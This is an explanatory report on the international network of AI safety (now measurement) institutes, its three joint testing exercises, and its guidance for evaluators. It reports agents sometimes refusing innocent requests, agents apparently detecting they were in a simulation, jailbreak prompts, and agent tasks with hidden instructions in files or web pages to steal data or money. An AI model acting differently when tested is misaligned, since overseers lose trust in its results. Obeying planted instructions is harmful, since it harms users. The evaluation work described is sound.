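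Governments have meanwhile taken up the subject in other forums. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September, when President Xi Jinping visited the White House, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.

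Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges the UK to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails, and argues that it needs the support of both the United States and China. On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for cooperation with Beijing on AI crisis hotlines but announced no agreement, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). Western governments seem more willing to hold diplomatic talks with China about the dangers of AI than to test models with it.

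### "Safety" leaves the name

The UK and US institutes, the two oldest, were the first to change their names. The UK's became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and in June of that year the US Department of Commerce renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which kept many of the same functions.

The American change followed Donald Trump's return to office. Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and the US institute's founding director had resigned. US funding for the network was also uncertain. According to Singer and colleagues, $3.8 million of the $11 million committed was to come through the US foreign aid agency, which the new administration had largely gutted.

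The network of AI safety institutes dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego that CAISI hosted alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, said that the network's priorities had evolved and that the science of evaluation had to keep pace with the technology. It also argued that good testing would build public trust, which was vital for AI adoption. The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name.

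The change drew little open criticism. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) pointed out the missing word without judging its removal. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interpreted the new name as a turn towards rigorous evaluation and away from a narrower focus on safety frameworks. The sharpest objection came a year before the change, ahead of the San Francisco meeting, when the Center for AI Policy's *A Recommendation for the First Meeting of AI Safety Institutes* urged the institutes to "reclaim safety as the focus" of international talks on AI.

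The new name is arguably more accurate, because testing was always at the centre of the institutes' work. But it also covers work that has little to do with danger. A network for measurement could spend its time helping businesses choose a model, and in July 2026 the British institute listed businesses' "wide spectrum of needs" among the reasons for better measurement. Some members have kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes. Canada still has an AI Safety Institute, which agreed in October to cooperate more closely with the British one, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

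Dropping "safety" from the network's name probably made it easier for the United States to stay. The American government declined to back the latest edition of Bengio's report, but it has remained in the network and is keen to claim credit for it. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI founded the network in November 2024, seven months before anything was called CAISI. It says the American aims in the network are to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter "authoritarian influence". A member with those aims would be unlikely to support a Chinese application to join.

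## What have the institutes done together?

Most of the joint work of the Institutes' Network concerns how to test AI models. Its members, nine countries and the EU, have run three joint testing exercises and, in July 2026, published their first guidance for testers. In between, they agreed on what a good risk assessment looks like and raised money for research on AI-generated content. Governments can't rely on one another's test results without shared methods, because two competent institutes can test the same model and get quite different scores.

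### Why scores differ

In a hypothetical example, two institutes give one model the same 200 maths problems. Institute A spends several days improving its instructions to the model, which then solves 188, or 94%. With Institute B's basic instruction, the model would solve 180, but B also limits the length of each answer, which cuts off ten of those solutions before the final number. B's scoring program accepts only plain digits, so it rejects another six correct answers written like "$1,200" instead of "1200". B therefore reports 164 out of 200, or 82%.

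Of the 12 points between their scores, 8 come from faults in B's test. The other 4 come from A's extra work to draw out what the model can do, which testers call capability elicitation. Neither institute is wrong about those 4 points, since A measured the model at its best and B measured it with little help. Scores can also vary with the language of the questions and with the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is.

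### Three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (hacking) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (hacking) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two for hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
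| Other participants | Members gave input | All the other members | All the other members except the United States |

In their first exercise, the institutes practised on a model that Meta had already released. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes nearly the same problem as the illustration. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore's institute first scored the model at 89.9%, while the American institute got 96.4% and the British one 94.8%. The three teams compared their code and logs and traced the gap to limits on answer length and how their software picked out the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

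The institutes could not resolve their differences on the second test by debugging. This test is a reading exercise that includes some unanswerable questions to show whether a model makes things up. The American institute scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had refined their instructions, while the other two had kept theirs basic. A government worried about the most a model can do would want the American figure, while one interested in what an ordinary user will get might prefer the British figure.

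Only the American institute ran the third test, on general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The testers gave it worked examples only in English, which may explain part of the gap.

In their second exercise, which they presented at the Paris summit, the institutes tested whether a model that handles harmful requests properly in English also does so in other languages. They prepared over 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. A separate model judged the answers, and then people who knew each language checked them.

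*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human reviewers accepted about 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. The institutes did only one run per language and used few reviewers, so small differences between languages are unreliable.

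The result about the judge is more reliable. The judge's ratings differed from the human reviewers' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Often a model's answer opened with a warning but still gave the harmful information, and the judge passed it because of the warning. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model's answer gave practical tips and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge passed this answer, but the human reviewer did not.

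Translation also changed what some prompts tested. The Canadian reviewers, who worked on Cantonese, found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" no longer worked, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

Meanwhile, the UK tested Mistral Large on hacking. It ran 40 challenges in English and Korean, and 13,000 prompts from a French test, ten times each. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives no scores for these tests. It reports that agreeing on prompts and software beforehand saved the institutes time they had lost in the first exercise.

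### Testing agents

In the third and largest exercise, the institutes tested AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language, all with simulated tools. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were innocent requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, for instance by emailing the wrong one of two people with the same name.

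The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one 23%. Not every failure was dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not use its tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed in execution. The French team concluded that a single pass rate for such different tasks was extremely hard to interpret, and wanted a separate rate for each kind.

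An agent can also seem safe because it is incompetent. The Canadian team found that both agents did better in Farsi than in English on innocent requests, including those with hidden instructions. The team suspected that the agents were worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A government that saw only the pass rates might conclude instead that the agents were safer in Farsi.

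The judging models did worse than in the second exercise. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient, and they were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In at least seven English cases, the agents seemed to detect that they were in a simulation, which adds to the doubts Bengio's report raises about safety tests.

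For the hacking tests, the British, Australian and EU teams changed one setting at a time to see what affected the scores. The choice of test mattered most. The better of the two models solved about two-thirds of the challenges in one set and a tenth of those in a harder one. Raising the amount of text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments) added almost no successes. A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's scores but not the other's, although the teams' closing summary mixes up the two models.

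The teams also found faults in the tests themselves. The instructions for one task gave the wrong filename, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. For one model, 40% of failed attempts showed signs of a problem with the test environment, such as a missing file or a lost connection. Seah and colleagues accept that such problems may have lowered the success rates. Underestimating success is more worrying than overestimating it in a test of hacking ability, because it makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

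### Who ran the tests?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published records of what each member did. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs in any exercise.

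Kenya's role grew. In the second exercise its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili, and in the third they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments, which were among the least reliable in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues argue that a country can contribute a good deal to such an exercise without becoming able to run one. They concede that the records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models. Canada was in a similar position, which suggests that national wealth is not the whole explanation. If the Network means to build testing capacity in more countries, an obvious first step would be to let each member run at least its own tasks.

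### Risk assessment and synthetic content

A test score doesn't tell a government whether a model is too risky. At the San Francisco launch, members published the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which lists six qualities that an assessment should have:

- **Actionable:** it leads to specific safeguards, for example because the assessors decided in advance how much risk to tolerate.
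- **Transparent:** the assessors disclose their methods and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial secrecy allow.
- **Comprehensive:** it uses several methods and considers harm in the real world, including the effects of widespread use.
- **Multistakeholder:** companies, academics, civil society and people whom the system may affect contribute.
- **Iterative:** the assessors repeat it during development and after release.
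- **Reproducible:** outsiders can repeat the work and check it.

This is a sensible checklist, but it doesn't set a tolerable level of risk, and members can apply and adapt their own assessments. So two governments could follow all six points and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Unlike the Seoul agreement, the statement cites the commitments in the Bletchley Declaration.

Members also agreed on a research agenda for synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video. They were concerned about fraud, impersonation, non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. They asked researchers to study how well current methods of identifying synthetic content withstand tampering, look for new methods, and develop safeguards that stop models from producing harmful content.

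NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the fact sheet for the launch, announced "more than $11 million" for this research. This included $3.8 million from the US foreign aid agency, USAID, $1.42 million from Australia, $1.8 million from South Korea, $3 million from the Knight Foundation, $1 million from the AI Safety Fund (which AI companies and philanthropists support) and $250,000 from the Omidyar Network. These amounts add up to $11.27 million, but South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, and the total includes only the first year. With all four years, the pledges come to $16.67 million.

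The headline figure overstates the funding for research on synthetic content, because it includes $3.8 million from USAID that was for several kinds of AI work in its partner countries. That money was for a single fiscal year, and the cuts at USAID make it unclear how much of it was spent. Without it, the first-year total falls to $7.47 million.

### Guidance for outside testers

In February 2026, after the third exercise, the members published eight points of consensus and five open questions from their San Diego meeting, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Some of the points are basic, such as having a clear reason for running a test. Others reflect the exercises, such as checking transcripts for faults and considering different languages and cultures.

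The fuller guidance followed in July. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which takes its author's name from the initials of the Network's new title, is for independent testers who use existing tests and have software score the answers. It takes them through four stages:

1. **Objectives and tests.** Testers first define what they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They then look for a test that measures it, avoiding those on which the best models all score near the top and those whose questions the models may have seen in training.
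2. **Comparability.** Testers should always score answers in the same way. Whether they should also give each model the same instructions depends on what they want to know.
3. **Elicitation.** Testers should try to draw out the level of ability that matters for their purpose, and record each change they make and its effect. Too little effort underestimates a model, but instructions tuned too closely to one test can also give a misleading score.
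4. **Running and logging.** Testers should keep suitable logs and look for faults before trusting a result.

The second stage addresses the problem with the 2024 reading test, on which the three institutes got different scores because they had written different instructions. The guidance also calls for checking automated scoring against human judgement on a sample of answers, which the second and third exercises showed was necessary.

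Its scope is narrow. It doesn't cover how a model tends to behave, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task, or the interpretation of results. A government worried about catastrophic misuse most needs help in these areas, though the members may have been wise to begin with something they could agree on.

Members addressed some of the open questions in separate papers, which AISI summarises. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. It recommends realistic test environments and measures that capture both the outcome and how the system reached it. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian institute argues that testers should be as open as possible about aims and methods, but withhold details that could help someone build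 a weapon or break a model's safeguards. The French institute advises testers with little time or money to work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, and then to start with quick, light tests.

### Has any of this changed a decision?

The French advice sets a standard that is hard for the joint exercises to meet. The three models the institutes named were already public, so the tests could not affect their release. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results of the second exercise as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release. The Network's reports on its exercises and meetings mention no release decision, standard or law that changed because of the exercises or meetings.

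The 2026 guidance is voluntary. It builds on an American document on AI testing, NIST AI 800-2, and notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires valid and reproducible evaluations. So the visible influence is that of national and EU rules on the Network. The Network may also influence those rules through staff, since the EU's AI Office, which enforces a law, took part in the second and third exercises, but that would be difficult to trace.

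The clearest effect is on the institutes' own methods. After the disagreements of 2024, they agreed on prompts and software before the next hacking tests. In the third exercise, they used two judging models instead of one. They also kept the models' verdicts off the main sheet that human reviewers filled in, as reviewers in the previous round had asked. A government that one day has to act on another's test results will need these improvements.

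The institutes ran three exercises in about nine months, but Adan and colleagues found no later one by October 2026. The July guidance leaves agents to other publications, although the institutes had devoted their largest exercise to them a year earlier. AISI says the next round of guidance will focus particularly on agents.
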